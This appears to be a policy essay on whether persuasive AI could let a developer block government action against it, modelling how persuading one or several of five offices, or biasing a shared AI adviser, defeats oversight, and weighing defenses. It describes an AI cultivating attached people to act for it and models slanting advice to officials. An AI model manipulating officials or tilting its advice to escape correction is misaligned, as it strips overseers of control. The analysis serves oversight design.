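Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that persuasive AI does not yet give a company much power over officials. The company had some of the most persuasive models in the world, but it still had to make concessions to get Fable 5 back online, and it failed to win over the Pentagon. There is no public evidence that Anthropic used its models to try to persuade officials, so this was not a real test of what the models could do.

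### Whether superhuman persuasion is plausible

"Superhuman persuasion" can mean persuading people better than the best humans can, which AI already does in text conversations. It can also mean getting almost anyone to do almost anything, but current results don't suggest that AI is approaching that ability. If the trend in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments continued, training a model with a thousand times as much computing power would increase its persuasive effect by less than five points.

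Special training could make a model more persuasive, but people have to tell the model whether it persuaded them, whereas a chess program can learn by playing millions of games against itself. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a system that picked the most promising replies, and it improved the leading companies' models by only about 0.6 points on average. Very few conversations exist in which someone talks a cabinet secretary out of an emergency order, so a model would have little to train on. A superhuman AI might get around this by simulating the people it has to persuade, but nobody knows how accurate such simulations would be.

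Apparent limits on AI persuasion have proved too low before. Bocconi University's *Persuasion scale why bigger AI doesn't mean better influence* describes a limit on how persuasive a single AI-written message can be, but the British experiments then found that conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than single messages. Voice, video and months of daily contact could raise the limit again.

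A smaller advantage might also be enough. In an online discussion of *Slightly super persuasion will do*, one participant imagines a likeable AI that gets several talented people attached to it and encourages them to act on its behalf. Con artists and cult leaders similarly look for the people most open to them. A developer could do the same if it needed help from any one of many officials, but not if it had to win over a particular one.

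### AI systems that advise officials

Officials increasingly use AI in their own work. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites a 2024 report in which 37 percent of British government departments were using AI and about as many were testing it or planning to use it. The share using it is probably much higher now.

Advice from a biased AI can be very persuasive. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two imaginary funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced good choices by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as effective when people were told it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Paid human advisers who promoted a fund had less influence.

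A model might discourage officials from acting even if its developer did not deliberately bias it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported what the person was already inclined to do. An official would therefore hear more reasons for the course they already favored, whether that was waiting or acting.

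The evidence on whether ordinary AI answers shift people's opinions is mixed. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a large effect when researchers told a model to argue for one side, but none when the model only provided information. A Yale experiment described by HumanXAI (2026) found that GPT-4o's default summaries of historical events moved readers in a liberal direction compared with Wikipedia's, even though the summaries were accurate.

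Summaries may be the greater risk for officials, because an official who asks a model for two pages on a developer's safety record may never learn what the model left out. If that developer also built the model, the developer has a conflict of interest. Officials would also struggle to notice false claims during a conversation. In the debater experiment, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied.

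### Five offices that can act alone, or five that must agree

The number of people a developer has to persuade depends on how the government divides its powers. Suppose any one of five offices could stop a developer on its own, and the developer has an 80 percent chance of persuading each office not to act, independently of the others. It avoids being stopped only if it persuades all five, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so even a very persuasive developer would usually fail.

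Now suppose that one action, such as seizing the company, needs approval from all five offices. The developer can block it by winning over any one of them. If the developer has an independent probability p of winning over each office, the action fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which is about 67 percent when p is 0.2.

| Chance of winning over each office (p) | Developer is safe if any one office can act | Developer is safe if all five must approve |
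|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Almost never | 23 percent |
| 0.2 | 0.03 percent | 67 percent |
| 0.5 | 3 percent | 97 percent |
| 0.8 | 33 percent | 99.97 percent |

AI persuasion is therefore a much greater threat to powers that need broad agreement. Divided authority already makes these powers slow to use, and even weak persuasion could block them.

The first case is too optimistic if some offices have less useful powers than others. An order to withdraw a public model, for example, does not stop training. The offices may also not be independent of each other. The president can give orders to Commerce, the Treasury, the Energy Department and the Pentagon, so persuading the president could stop all four from acting. Judges and US state officials do not work for the president, which makes their powers more valuable.

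A shared AI adviser would also link the offices' decisions. If all five offices always followed the same AI system, and the developer had an 80 percent chance of tilting it, the developer would be safe 80 percent of the time instead of 33 percent. If there were an even chance that the offices followed the shared adviser or decided independently, the figure would be 56 percent:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.56

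When all five must approve, a shared adviser has the opposite effect. If each office has a 20 percent chance of refusing but all follow the same advice, the action fails 20 percent of the time instead of 67 percent. This assumes that biasing the shared system is as hard as persuading one office, but it could be easier, especially for the company that built the system.

### Defenses and their costs

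The most direct defense is to let any of several independent offices use the same power on its own. This also makes mistakes more likely. If each of five offices had a 5 percent chance of wrongly shutting down a developer in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23 percent. A rival developer could also use persuasive AI to get one of them to act.

Officials can also agree in advance on what will trigger a measure. For example, if a developer keeps inspectors out for 48 hours, a rule might require its cloud company to pause the developer's training until the inspectors get in. The developer would then have to persuade people that it had let them in, which is much harder than arguing about whether AI is dangerous. However, a fixed rule can trigger a measure when none is needed, and a developer can stay just within the rule. Permission that expires unless an official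 renews it also makes persuasion harder, because the developer needs the official to act. But renewals can become automatic, and a distracted official could shut down a harmless company by forgetting one.

Disclosing the use of AI is easy but does little to weaken persuasion. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes an experiment in which labelled messages still persuaded people, and the chatbot in Lin's experiments persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to change their minds. Disclosure is more useful for investigations. If officials had to record which AI systems they consulted, investigators could later discover that five offices had relied on the same one.

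Limiting how much a company can send to officials looks more promising, because AI lost its advantage over debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Courts already limit the length of written arguments. But a short limit would keep out useful information, and a superhuman AI might be able to persuade an official in only 50 words.

Officials could also ask several models from different companies and look into any disagreement. This works less well if the models learned the same errors from similar training data, or if one developer is so far ahead that no other model can check its work. Rival companies' models may also have their own biases. Careful checking also takes time. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which permanent warnings helped people judge when to rely on AI, while other measures reduced over-reliance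 but slowed decisions. The Commerce Department sent its letter three days after Fable 5's release, and another week of checking would have more than tripled that time.
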